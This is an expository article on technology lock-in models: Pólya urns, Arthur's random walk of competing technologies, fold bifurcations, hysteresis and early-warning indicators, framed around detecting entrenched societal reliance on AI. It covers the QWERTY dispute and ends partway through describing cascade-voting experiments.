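# Pólya urn lock-in and fold-bifurcation bistability in models of technology adoption

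## How a technology choice can become hard to reverse

Whether statistics could warn a society before its reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) becomes hard to reverse depends on how reliance on a technology becomes entrenched. Models of adoption describe two ways this can happen. In one, early accidents give a technology a lead that later adopters reinforce. The standard model of this is the Pólya urn, a random process in which each draw of a coloured ball adds another ball of the same colour. In the other, an outside condition such as price drifts until it reaches a point, called a fold bifurcation, where the state the population was in ceases to exist. A common claim is that only the fold is preceded by warning signs.

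The statistical question is particularly relevant to researchers of gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that the piecemeal replacement of human labour and judgement by AI could end in an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence. They call for early-warning indicators and research into where the tipping points lie. Their premise is contentious, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios, but the statistical question does not depend on that premise.

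### The response function and its equilibria

Suppose people choose, one after another, between a new technology and an old one. The adoption share, x, is the fraction of adopters, or of current users, who have chosen the new one. The response function, f(x), gives the probability that the next chooser takes the new technology when its share is x. If people paid no attention to one another, f would be a flat line. It slopes upward when a technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (Lenton, Powell and colleagues, 2025) describes several mechanisms that can produce this effect. Manufacturers learn by doing and cut their costs, a telephone network gains value with each subscriber, and people copy their neighbours or take a neighbour's choice as evidence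 that the technology is good.

Feedbacks of this kind often give the curve an S shape. A handful of adopters persuades hardly anyone, a middling number persuades many, and near the top only the holdouts remain. One such curve, with purely illustrative numbers, is

f(x) = 0.076 + 0.848(3x² − 2x³).

The curve f(x) gives the probability that the next chooser takes the new technology when its current share is x. A share is an equilibrium if f(x) = x, because the share then stays the same on average. On a graph with the share on the horizontal axis and the probability on the vertical axis, the equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. This curve has three, at about 10%, 50% and 90%.

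The equilibrium at 90% is stable because small disturbances die out. If the share rises to 95%, the next chooser takes the new technology with a probability of only about 92%, which pulls the share down. If it falls to 80%, the probability is about 84%, which pulls the share up. The equilibrium at 10% is stable for the same reason. The equilibrium at 50% is unstable because any departure from it tends to grow. At a share of 60% the probability is about 63%, and at 40% it is about 37%. The share therefore tends towards 90% when it is above 50% and towards 10% when it is below. Writers on the diffusion of innovations call such a threshold the critical mass.

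### Chance selection and parameter change

Suppose price, quality and every other outside condition stay the same, so that the curve does not move, and the first ten adopters split evenly. The population is then at the watershed. One more choice moves the share to about 55% or about 45%, and the curve makes the next person more likely to choose the same way. A run of coincidences among the first few dozen adopters can therefore determine whether the technology finishes near 90% or near 10%, even though the curve is the same in both cases. Once ten thousand people have chosen, a single choice moves the share by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so chance has much less effect. W. Brian Arthur's 1989 paper made this process, chance selection, familiar to economists.

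A parameter change can move the population to a different equilibrium without luck. Suppose the population has settled at 10% and the new technology slowly becomes cheaper. Price here is a control parameter, an outside condition that changes slowly compared with adoption. As the price falls, the next chooser becomes somewhat more likely to take the new technology at every share, so the whole curve rises. The stable equilibrium rises from 10% and the unstable one falls from 50%. When the curve has risen by a little over four percentage points, the two meet at a share of about 27% and vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation. Only the upper equilibrium remains, by then at about 96%, and the population moves there regardless of who chooses first.

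The control parameter is distinct from the thing that tips. Lenton and colleagues distinguish adoption from the factors that influence it, because no single price threshold determines when the shift happens. In Norway, the tipping point for electric cars coincided with parity in the total cost of ownership, while in China it coincided more closely with parity in the purchase price. American buyers of plant-based milk, about 15% of the market, have paid double the price of dairy milk. For AI, capability and price are candidates for the control parameter, and people's use of the systems might tip.

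Climate research has produced a finer classification. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes tipping caused by a bifurcation, tipping caused by noise, and tipping that depends on the rate of change. Noise-induced tipping occurs when fluctuations push a system out of a stable state it has already settled into, whereas chance selection in an urn happens before the system has settled.

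Rate-induced tipping is harder to fit into the simple contrast between luck and folds. It happens when an outside condition changes so fast that the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium, even though the equilibrium never disappears. In Ashwin and colleagues' simplest example, a stable and an unstable equilibrium move at the same constant speed, a fixed distance apart. Below a critical speed, the system follows the stable equilibrium with a fixed lag. Above that speed, the unstable equilibrium overtakes the system, which then runs away from the stable one. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) raises the question of whether most tipping in nature is of this kind. The fold model assumes that the outside condition changes slowly, but AI capability may not change slowly compared with its users' habits.

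### Path dependence, lock-in, bistability and hysteresis

These four ideas are distinct, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another, but discussions of irreversible adoption tend to conflate them.

Path dependence means the long-run outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present conditions. The economic historian Puffert illustrates this with railway gauge in the survey *Path dependence*. More than half of the world's railway routes now use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The gauge comes from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle on which George Stephenson had worked.

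Path dependence often involves chance but does not require it. An introduction for historical social scientists, also titled *Path dependence*, distinguishes deterministic from stochastic versions and includes the Pólya urn among its formal models. In a deterministic version, two populations under identical conditions diverge only because they started on different sides of a threshold.

Lock-in is a stronger condition, in which ordinary further events no longer change which technology prevails. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to the economist Paul David, typing schools taught touch-typing on it first, offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Lock-in does not imply that the winner is inferior. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of David's account, cite ergonomic studies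 that found the rival Dvorak layout had an advantage of two to six percent at most. Not all authors use the term in the same way. Puffert writes that David and Arthur apply it to a stable equilibrium, whereas Lenton and colleagues use it for the mechanisms, such as infrastructure, standards and social norms, that hold a new state in place.

A system is bistable when it has two stable equilibria under the same conditions. For example, the British drive on the left and the French on the right, in similar cars, and each convention sustains itself. Bistability depends on the response function, not on the population's history, so the S-shaped curve above is bistable even if adoption has always been at 10% and nobody suspects that it could be 90%.

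Hysteresis means that undoing a shift requires reversing the condition that triggered it well past the trigger point. For example, a temporary subsidy can tip a market that then stays tipped after the subsidy ends. Raising the illustrative curve by just over four points eliminates the lower equilibrium and sends the share of adopters to 96%. Returning the curve to its original position lowers the share only to 90%. The curve has to fall a further four points below that position before the upper equilibrium also disappears, at a share of about 73%, and adoption falls back.

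Hysteresis is a kind of path dependence, since the present price alone is not enough to tell which of the two states a population is in. But the state depends on past prices, not on chance events that affected particular adopters. After a fold, restoring the old conditions is not enough to reverse the change. A government would have to push them further back than that, or move a large part of the population across the threshold between the two states at once. After chance selection, there may be no changed condition to restore, so the remaining options are a coordinated move or a new intervention that alters the curve.

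### Critical slowing down

Price shocks, scandals and months of unusual publicity constantly disturb a population near a stable equilibrium. The population recovers quickly when it is far from a fold, but more slowly as the fold approaches, which is called critical slowing down. In the drawing, when the curve crosses the diagonal at a wide angle, a disturbed share is well away from the probability that a new adopter chooses the technology, so new choices soon bring the share back. Shortly before the fold, the curve lies almost along the diagonal near the crossing. The probability is then so close to the disturbed share that new choices correct it very slowly, and at the fold the recovery rate reaches zero.

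An observer can detect slow recovery directly by timing the system's return after each known shock. Where shocks are hard to identify, the observer can instead use the two usual early-warning indicators, the correlation between successive observations and the variance. When a system recovers slowly, more of each disturbance carries over into the next observation, so successive observations become more alike and their correlation rises. Disturbances also accumulate, so the swings become wider and the variance rises.

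Early-warning signals based on slowing down are appealing because they require only a record of the technology's share over time, not a correct theory of why people adopt it. In principle, they also come early enough to act on, because slowing down begins while the old state still exists and a modest policy change might preserve it. Once the population has passed the fold, hysteresis means that restoring the old state takes a much larger policy change.

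Lenton and colleagues require data that represent the system's dynamics, sampled often enough to resolve its recovery and over a long enough period to show a change in that recovery. The disturbances must also not be strongly correlated in time. They concede that social data often do not meet these requirements. Even a clear loss of resilience does not guarantee a tipping point. In the competition models they discuss, an old technology loses resilience in the same way whether it is about to be replaced abruptly or to move smoothly into coexistence with its rival. Proverbio (2022), in *Classification and Detection of Critical Transitions*, therefore treats the indicators as tools for assessing risk, not for prediction. The pressure on a system may ease before the fold, or a large fluctuation may tip it early.

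Under chance selection, a technology's share in an urn also becomes sluggish, even though no outside condition is eroding an equilibrium. This happens because each new adoption is a smaller part of the accumulated total. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the slowing alone which process produced it.

### Choice of provider and level of delegation

For AI, "adoption share" can mean either the fraction of users who have chosen a given provider or tool over its rivals, or the level of delegation, which is the extent to which people or organisations leave to AI systems tasks and decisions they would otherwise handle themselves. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) define this level for a single learner as the fraction of tasks the learner hands to AI within a short period. Their model has two stable outcomes under the same conditions, one with high skill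 and little delegation and the other with low skill and heavy delegation. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can determine which outcome the learner reaches.

The two quantities can vary independently. A law firm might change its AI provider every quarter and still be unable to draft a contract without one. A hospital's contract and data formats might tie it to a single supplier for a tool its doctors rarely use.

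The feedbacks also differ. Stored data, compatible software and colleagues' habits can tie a user to one provider. Delegation to AI can reinforce itself because unused skills decay. It can also do so through what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human ability to do it, making the takeover more likely.

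People can reverse a choice of provider by moving to a competitor, but to reverse a high level of delegation they must do the work themselves again, and some may no longer be able to. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), which also models delegation as a rate between zero and one, argues that once human capability has fallen close to zero, even removing the AI completely does not restore it.

Gradual disempowerment is a concern about how much people delegate to AI overall, so strong competition among AI companies would not reduce it if people delegated the same decisions to whichever company was ahead. Kulveit and colleagues accordingly suggest tracking measures such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems. Data on AI companies' market shares are much easier to find, but they don't measure delegation. Those shares could swing from month to month while the level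 of delegation approached a fold.

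## Arthur's model of two competing technologies

W. Brian Arthur set out his model of chance selection in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Most people now cite the journal version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989). According to IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued the working paper, the journal version took six years and 14 rewrites. Scott Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that the article has over 13,000 citations.

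Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each owner of the old equipment waits until it wears out, then chooses A or B and keeps it for good (an assumption that a monthly subscription to an AI provider breaks). Half of the owners, whom Arthur calls R-agents, have a natural preference for A. The other half, the S-agents, prefer B. Every earlier adoption of a technology makes it more valuable to the next person, so each payoff has a fixed part and a part that grows:

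| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-agent | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of agents who have already chosen each technology, a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. Returns are increasing when r and s are positive. Agents cannot wait for a technology to improve, they do not care what later adopters will do, and nobody owns A or B or can set its price. Arthur's "historical small events" are whatever an observer does not know. The observer knows all the payoffs but not when each machine will wear out, so the order in which R-agents and S-agents arrive looks to the observer like a series of coin tosses.

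Each agent's choice depends on A's lead, d = n_A − n_B. An S-agent chooses A over B once A's extra adopters outweigh the agent's natural preference, when d exceeds (b_S − a_S)/s. An R-agent chooses B over A when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R)/r. Puffert adapts a numerical example from Arthur in which an agent's favourite starts with a payoff of 10, the other technology starts with 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. The natural preference is therefore worth 2 and each adoption 0.1, so the critical lead is 2/0.1 = 20. When A leads by exactly 20, an S-agent is indifferent. If, for simplicity, ties go to the leader, both types choose A from then on, so A's lead keeps growing and the market never returns to B.

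### A random walk, not an urn

Between the two critical values, the lead rises by one when an R-agent arrives and falls by one when an S-agent does. This is a random walk with absorbing barriers, which are states the process cannot leave. The same problem describes two gamblers who bet one coin at a time until one of them has none left.

The odds that the next agent adopts A depend on A's absolute lead over B, rather than on its share of adoptions as in a Pólya urn, although writers often treat the model as one. A lead of 20 is a share of 60% after 100 adoptions, 51% after 1,000 and 50.1% after 10,000. The share at which S-agents switch from B to A therefore approaches one half as adoptions accumulate, and no fixed response function f(x) can describe the process.

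With barriers at a lead of D in either direction, lock-in takes D² arrivals on average. If the lead is d, the next arrival makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, and the average of (d + 1)² and (d − 1)² is d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by one per arrival on average, and lock-in comes when it reaches D². For D = 20, the average wait is 400 arrivals, but half of all histories lock in within about 300, and one in ten have not locked in after 800. If A locks in after 400 arrivals, it has 210 adopters to B's 190, a narrow majority.

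Halving the strength of increasing returns doubles D and quadruples the wait, to 1,600 arrivals in this example. Lock-in is inevitable only if adopters keep arriving forever, so a longer wait can prevent it in a market of limited size. *Competing Technologies* (Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2010) reports simulations of such a market. Each agent had a natural inclination of 0.8 towards one technology and 0.2 towards the other, and each adoption added 0.01 to the inclination towards the adopted technology. This puts the barriers at leads of 60 and makes the average wait 3,600 arrivals. In ten runs with 10,000 adopters, the market locked in, though not in every run. When the value of an adoption was halved to 0.005, the market often failed to lock in. This agrees with the random-walk calculation, in which halving the value moves the barriers to 120, lengthens the average wait to 14,400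 arrivals, and raises the expected share of histories still open after 10,000 adopters from about 4% to about 54%.

Chance decides which technology wins only when the two types of agent arrive in nearly equal numbers or the barriers are close. With equal numbers of each type and barriers at D, the chance that A wins from a lead of d is (D + d)/2D, which is one half at the start. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that restates the model, gives the formula for unequal numbers. For D = 20, A wins 69% of the time if 51% of arrivals are R-agents and 98% of the time if 55% are.

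### Nothing weakens before lock-in

Suppose a burst of publicity brings in five extra R-agents and moves the lead from 0 to 5. Until the lead reaches a barrier, each new arrival is as likely to widen it as to narrow it. Later choices therefore don't tend to return the lead to zero, whereas near a stable equilibrium they would tend to undo the disturbance. The lead's recovery rate is zero from the first adopter onwards, so it cannot fall as lock-in approaches, and critical slowing down cannot occur.

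The share drifts back towards 50% only because later adopters dilute earlier ones. A lead of 5 gives a share of 55% among 50 adopters and 50.5% among 500. The drift slows as the total grows, which is the same ageing that affects urns.

A comparison with constant returns shows why better statistics would not help. If earlier adoptions add nothing to the payoffs (r and s are both zero), R-agents always choose A and S-agents always choose B. The lead can grow without limit, but it grows more slowly than the total number of adoptions. After 10,000 adoptions it is typically about 100, which puts the shares half a percentage point away from an even split, and in the long run they approach 50% each. If the same agents arrive in the same order in a market with constant returns and in one with increasing returns, the adoption records are identical until the lead reaches a barrier in the second market,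 so until then no indicator computed from those records can give a warning in one market but not the other.

An observer who knew the payoffs could make a better forecast. With barriers at 20, A has an 87.5% chance of winning when it leads by 15. But unlike an early-warning indicator, this forecast requires knowing why people adopt and how much they value one another's choices.

### The rising cost of reversal

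After lock-in, every new adopter adds to A's advantage. In Puffert's numbers, when A's lead has reached 120, its extra adopters are worth 12 to everyone, so an S-agent gets 10 more from A than from B, and an R-agent gets 14 more. A subsidy to B of less than 10 changes nobody's choice. A subsidy of more than 14 makes everybody choose B, and if the government maintains it, B takes over the market. With a subsidy between 10 and 14, R-agents choose A and S-agents choose B, so the walk resumes between new barriers, which for a subsidy of 12 are at leads of 100 and 140. Arthur describes trying to keep two such technologies in balance by subsidising the one that is behind as a policy on a "razor-edge".

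As A's lead grows, the total cost of intervening rises faster than the subsidy per adopter. To make B self-sustaining, the government must pay for enough adoptions to move the lead from A's side to B's barrier. If it starts at the moment of lock-in, with a lead of 20, it must pay for 40 adoptions. Even if it pays only what an R-agent would require at each step, the total is about 80 in the units of the payoffs. If it starts at a lead of 120, it must pay for 140 adoptions, at a total of nearly 1,000. The cost grows roughly with the square of the distance the lead must move. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to tilt the process at the outset, since the same intervention may achieve nothing later.

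A lock-in can persist even when the rival technology improves. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar simulated a breakthrough in B after A had captured two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters. They made both types of agent prefer B, raising the S-agents' preference for it from 0.6 points to about 8, but the lock-ins never broke. Only changes ten times larger reversed them. Removing the network effect for S-agents tended to restore the balance between A and B, because those agents then followed their natural preference regardless of A's lead. On this evidence, a policy that makes users less dependent on what others have chosen is more promising than one that improves the losing technology.

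### The four properties

Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as good dam sites run out. If r and s are negative, R-agents also choose B once A's lead is large enough, and S-agents also choose A once B's lead is large enough. The barriers therefore reflect the walk instead of absorbing it, so the lead stays within fixed bounds and the shares again approach 50%.

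Arthur compares the three regimes by four properties. An outcome is efficient if adopters have not passed over options that would have had higher payoffs. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs, at any stage, can still alter some later choices. It is predictable if an observer who knows the payoffs can forecast market shares with an error that shrinks to zero. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events eventually lead to the same market shares.

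| Returns to adoption | Long-run share of A | Always efficient | Always flexible | Predictable | Ergodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | 0% or 100% | No | No | No | No |

Arthur notes that the possible inefficiency is separate from the role of chance. In the version with R-agents and S-agents, neither technology is better for everyone. To show an inferior technology winning, he uses another example in which all agents are alike. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first agent chooses A, which makes A still better for the next agent, and so on. After 90 adoptions A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen it. Chance plays no part in this example, so an observer could predict from the start that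 A would win.

Increasing returns do not guarantee a monopoly. Arthur acknowledges that both technologies can survive if learning runs out and payoffs level off. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016) cites a proof by Andrea Bassanini and Giovanni Dosi that sufficiently varied preferences can keep a market divided even when returns increase without limit. It also reports Ulrich Witt's objection that the model starts with an empty market, whereas real newcomers usually challenge an incumbent and sometimes displace it. Small frictions can also prevent lock-in. When Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that people ignore differences in market share below 5%, lock-in disappeared in nine runs out of ten. The barrier is a lead of 60, which exceeds 5% of the market only among the first 1,200 adopters, and few runs reach it that early.

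### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur left open whether his results describe any part of the actual economy. The QWERTY keyboard made the idea famous. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) argued that the keyboard's dominance was far from settled at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Christopher Sholes had arranged the keys as he did because typebars jammed, a problem that rival designs avoided. One rival, the "Ideal" keyboard, had ten letters in its home row that suffice for over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on QWERTY.

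David's explanation is based on touch typing, which instructors developed in the late 1880s for the Remington company's QWERTY machines. Manufacturers could change a machine's keys cheaply, and ever more cheaply over time, but trained typists could not easily learn a new layout. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists. David cites Arthur's working paper for the claim that early accidents can have large effects, but his own account also includes the compatibility between a machine and a typist's skill, and buyers' expectations about which keyboard would win, both of which Arthur's model lacks.

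He went further and wrote that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard reportedly paid for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY was inferior. They judged the experiments behind the claims for Dvorak dubious and preferred others in which retraining could never be profitable. In *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of their argument published in *Reason*, they accept that the past influences the present but dispute that it locks people into choices that no longer suit them.

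Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds to Arthur's example of the inferior winner. If B will eventually pay much more than A, B's owner can sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later. Markets should therefore avoid an inefficient outcome if people can foresee it and avoiding it is worth the cost. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such outcomes in laboratory markets in 2009 and found none. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) presents this result as support for Liebowitz and Margolis.

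Puffert replies that the participants in the historical cases lacked foresight, since nobody knows the future payoffs of an untried technology. He accepts that Liebowitz and Margolis have shown that there is no market failure in staying with QWERTY today, but points out that they never dealt with David's mechanism, typing instruction by third parties. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on rival keyboards, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. Puffert cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, well below the 20–40% claimed in the advertising that David quoted. David, answering his critics, distinguished tests for non-ergodicity from judgements about economic significance, which require a comparison with histories that did not happen.

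The claim that history selected QWERTY, so that a different sequence of early events would have produced another standard, needs different evidence from the claim that QWERTY is worse than the alternatives the world could have had. Typing tests bear only on the second claim. Even if QWERTY and Dvorak performed equally well, early events could still have determined which became the standard. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, challenges the first claim more directly by arguing that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and technical problems. Cantner and Vannuccini take him to mean that QWERTY would win again if history could be rerun. If he is right, QWERTY is not an example of chance selection, however hard it is to abandon now. The evidence seems to favour Liebowitz and Margolis on the size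 of the inefficiency, while David's account of the selection remains plausible but unproven.

The two claims are easier to separate in other cases, such as railway gauge, where the evidence of historical selection is strong. George Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches, and Puffert argues that if they had won, the later history of gauge around the world would have been different. He attributes the resulting inefficiency to limited foresight rather than market failure.

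Britain's small coal wagons, by contrast, survived until nationalisation after the Second World War, even though the historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. Collieries owned many of the old wagons, regulation protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the fleet at once. The wagons' survival did not depend on a lucky early lead over an equal rival.

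## The Pólya urn and its nonlinear versions

In urn models, the next choice depends on a technology's share, whereas in Arthur's random walk it depends on the technology's absolute lead. This small change leads to several possible long-run outcomes, only some of which resemble lock-in, and gives the share a measurable rate of recovery after a disturbance.

### Working the original urn by hand

Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and after each draw we return the ball with another of its colour. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, notes that Pólya used the model to describe, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. For technology adoption, a red ball represents an adopter of technology A and a black ball an adopter of B. The response function is the diagonal, f(x) = x.

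The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3, and after another red the third is red with probability 3/4. Three reds in a row therefore have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and so does black, red, red. The total probability of two reds in three draws is therefore 1/4. By symmetry, the probability of exactly one red is also 1/4, as is the probability of none.

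If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every number of red draws from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1) after n draws, so 3 reds in 100 draws are as likely as 50. The share of red balls moves less and less and settles at a limit. This limit is uniformly distributed, so every share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. A larger starting stock narrows the distribution. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the limit falls within about 11 percentage points of an even split in roughly two out of three runs.

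Pemantle remarks that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this random limit, and that economists call it "lock-in". The term fits loosely, because one technology eventually takes the lead for good but the other keeps a constant fraction of new adopters forever. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, there is an 80% chance that both technologies end with more than a tenth of the market, and no chance that either takes all of it.

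Early draws keep their influence. If the first ball is red, the chance that the millionth is red is 2/3, and if the first is black it is 1/3. Given the limiting share of red, say 63%, the draws have exactly the same statistics as independent tosses of a coin that lands red 63% of the time. No indicator computed from a single adoption record can therefore distinguish adopters who copy one another in strict proportion from adopters who ignore one another.

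### Feedback above and below proportional

Suppose the odds of choosing A over B are n_A^β to n_B^β, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters. The original urn has β = 1. With β = 2, a technology that leads by two adopters to one attracts the next person with probability 4/5, at three to one with probability 9/10, and at four to one with probability 16/17. If each technology starts with one adopter, the one that wins the first draw has a 54% chance of winning every later draw.

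Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, give the general condition. If β is above 1, one technology wins every draw after some point, whatever the early history, but this never happens if β is 1 or less. They use a device that helps show why, in which each technology gains adopters independently and, when it has n adopters, waits an average of 1/n^β units of time for the next one. The order in which the two technologies gain adopters then has the same probabilities as the draws from the urn. With β = 1, the average waits 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so both technologies keep gaining adopters forever. With β = 2, they add up to about 1.64, so a technology can gain infinitely many adopters in a finite time. When one technology does so, the other still has only finitely many adopters and gets no more draws.

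Only this version of the urn has the single winner that the word "lock-in" suggests. In a narrow intermediate case, where feedback grows faster than n but more slowly than any higher power of n (n log n, for example), the winner's share approaches 100% while the loser keeps gaining adopters forever.

When β is below 1, two equally attractive technologies always approach 50% each. Gottfried and Grosskinsky also allow one technology to be intrinsically more attractive, which multiplies its odds of being chosen next by a constant. If A has a 10% advantage, its share tends to about 55% when β = 0.5 and about 72% when β = 0.9. When β = 1, any advantage eventually gives A the whole market. The original urn's uniform spread of outcomes therefore requires exactly proportional feedback and exactly equal technologies. When β is above 1, the winner is random, and the less attractive technology can take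 the whole market.

### The convergence theorem

A nonlinear urn can have a response function f of almost any shape. The statisticians Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth published the basic result in 1980, and Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski extended it later in the decade. *The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2024) restates it for choices between two options. If f has at most finitely many jumps, the share converges with probability one to an equilibrium of f. The equilibria it can reach are the stable ones, where the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below as the share rises. For the earlier illustrative S-shaped curve, the possible limits are therefore 10% and 90%.

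The argument rests on the size of each step. After t adoptions, one more changes the share x as follows:

new share = x + (X − x)/(t + 1),

where X is 1 if the newcomer chooses A and 0 otherwise. On average X equals f(x), so the share drifts by (f(x) − x)/(t + 1), upwards where the curve is above the diagonal and downwards where it is below. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper bound, the drift can carry the share any distance. The variance that chance adds at each step is at most 1/4 divided by (t + 1)², and these terms have a finite sum, so the fluctuations die out. The share must then come to rest where the drift is zero. At an unstable equilibrium, the remaining fluctuations are enough to push the share off, and the drift carries it away.

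The theorem requires that earlier choices influence the next one only through the share, not through the total number of adopters or the identity of the most recent ones. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that f only needs to describe people who come late in the sequence, so early adopters may break this rule. Every choice must also count forever. The simple division into stable and unstable equilibria assumes that the curve meets the diagonal a finite number of times and crosses it each time. To guarantee that every stable equilibrium has some chance of being the outcome, f must stay strictly between 0 and 1.

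At a fold, the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, explain that the share can converge to such a touchpoint if the curve meets the diagonal smoothly. In a population with constant fluctuations, a disturbance would eventually push the share past the touchpoint, but in an urn the fluctuations may die out before that happens.

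The theorem also does not guarantee that a mature market is near its limit. Franchini (2025), in *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments*, proves that only shares outside the range between the lowest and highest equilibria become exponentially unlikely as adoptions accumulate. With the illustrative curve, a market at 60% after a million adoptions would be unusual but not astonishing. Near the unstable equilibrium at 50%, total adoptions must grow about 13-fold for the share's distance from that equilibrium to double.

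### Why an urn slows down as it ages

Write the share as z + y, where z is a stable equilibrium and y a small deviation from it. Near z, the curve is almost a straight line with slope f′(z), so the drift formula becomes

average change in y per adoption ≈ −(1 − f′(z)) · y/t.

The recovery rate per adoption is (1 − f′(z))/t. It falls towards zero as t grows, even though the curve and everything else about the market remain the same. Adding up the changes from t₀ adoptions to t gives

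y(t) ≈ y(t₀) · (t/t₀)^−(1 − f′(z)).

With f′(z) = 0.5, the deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of adoptions, so the total must quadruple to halve it. This takes 3,000 further adoptions when there have been 1,000, and 300,000 when there have been 100,000. Because of this ageing, an observer who counts adoptions between a shock and the recovery will see recovery become 100 times slower even though no bifurcation is near.

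Autocorrelation is equally misleading. Suppose an analyst records the share every 1,000 adoptions and f′(z) is 0.25. Across repeated histories, the correlation between one record and the next is about 0.84 after 1,000 adoptions, 0.98 after 10,000 and 0.998 after 100,000. The correlation rises even without feedback. If f is flat, so that people ignore one another, the values are 0.71, 0.95 and 0.995. They rise because consecutive records have a growing fraction of their adopters in common.

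When f′(z) is below 0.5, the variance of the share falls roughly as 1/t, as it does for the average of independent coin tosses. When f′(z) is between 0.5 and 1, the variance falls more slowly, as t to the power −2(1 − f′(z)). Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote both regimes for the urn with β below 1, where the slope at an even split is β. In the slower regime, the leader changes only finitely often. A permanent leader is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, because one technology may stay ahead forever while its lead in market share shrinks to zero.

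Rising autocorrelation with falling variance can therefore help distinguish ageing from an approaching fold, where both should rise. The test relies on disturbances staying the same size. If marketing campaigns grow with the market, the variance might rise in an ageing urn too.

A better correction is to measure time in months rather than in adopters. The recovery formula depends only on the ratio t/t₀, so with a fixed curve each halving of a deviation requires the same proportional growth in the number of adopters. If the total grows by a constant 10% a month, recovery measured in months does not slow, and with f′(z) = 0.5 a deviation halves in about 15 months. If growth then falls to 1% a month, halving takes about 139 months. A maturing market would therefore show this apparent loss of resilience just because fewer newcomers arrive.

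When f′(z) is close to 1, even proportional growth brings hardly any recovery. In 1949 Bernard Friedman studied an urn in which every draw adds balls of both colours. Pemantle gives the example of adding 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one of the other. The share is certain to return to 50% eventually, however lopsided the early draws. But the slope of the response function is 999/1,001, and the formula implies that the total number of draws must grow by a factor of about 10^150 to halve a deviation. The limit therefore has no practical significance, and the market would look permanently locked in.

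### Experiments with two-choice questions

A group of Japanese physicists and their colleagues have measured response functions directly in several experiments. In *Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment*, Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi (2011) asked students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mosquito's or a honeybee's wings beat faster. In 2010, 62 students at Kitasato University answered 100 questions, in two groups of 31. In 2011, 104 students at Hokkaido University answered 120 questions, in two groups of 52.

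Each student answered a question alone, then again after seeing how many of the previous few participants had chosen each option, and finally after seeing the count for everyone earlier in the group. For the question of who composed the "Pathétique" symphony, one screen showed 9 earlier answers for Tchaikovsky and 22 for Beethoven, so anyone who followed the majority would have been wrong. Students earned more for correct answers, so those who did not know the answer had a reason to copy.

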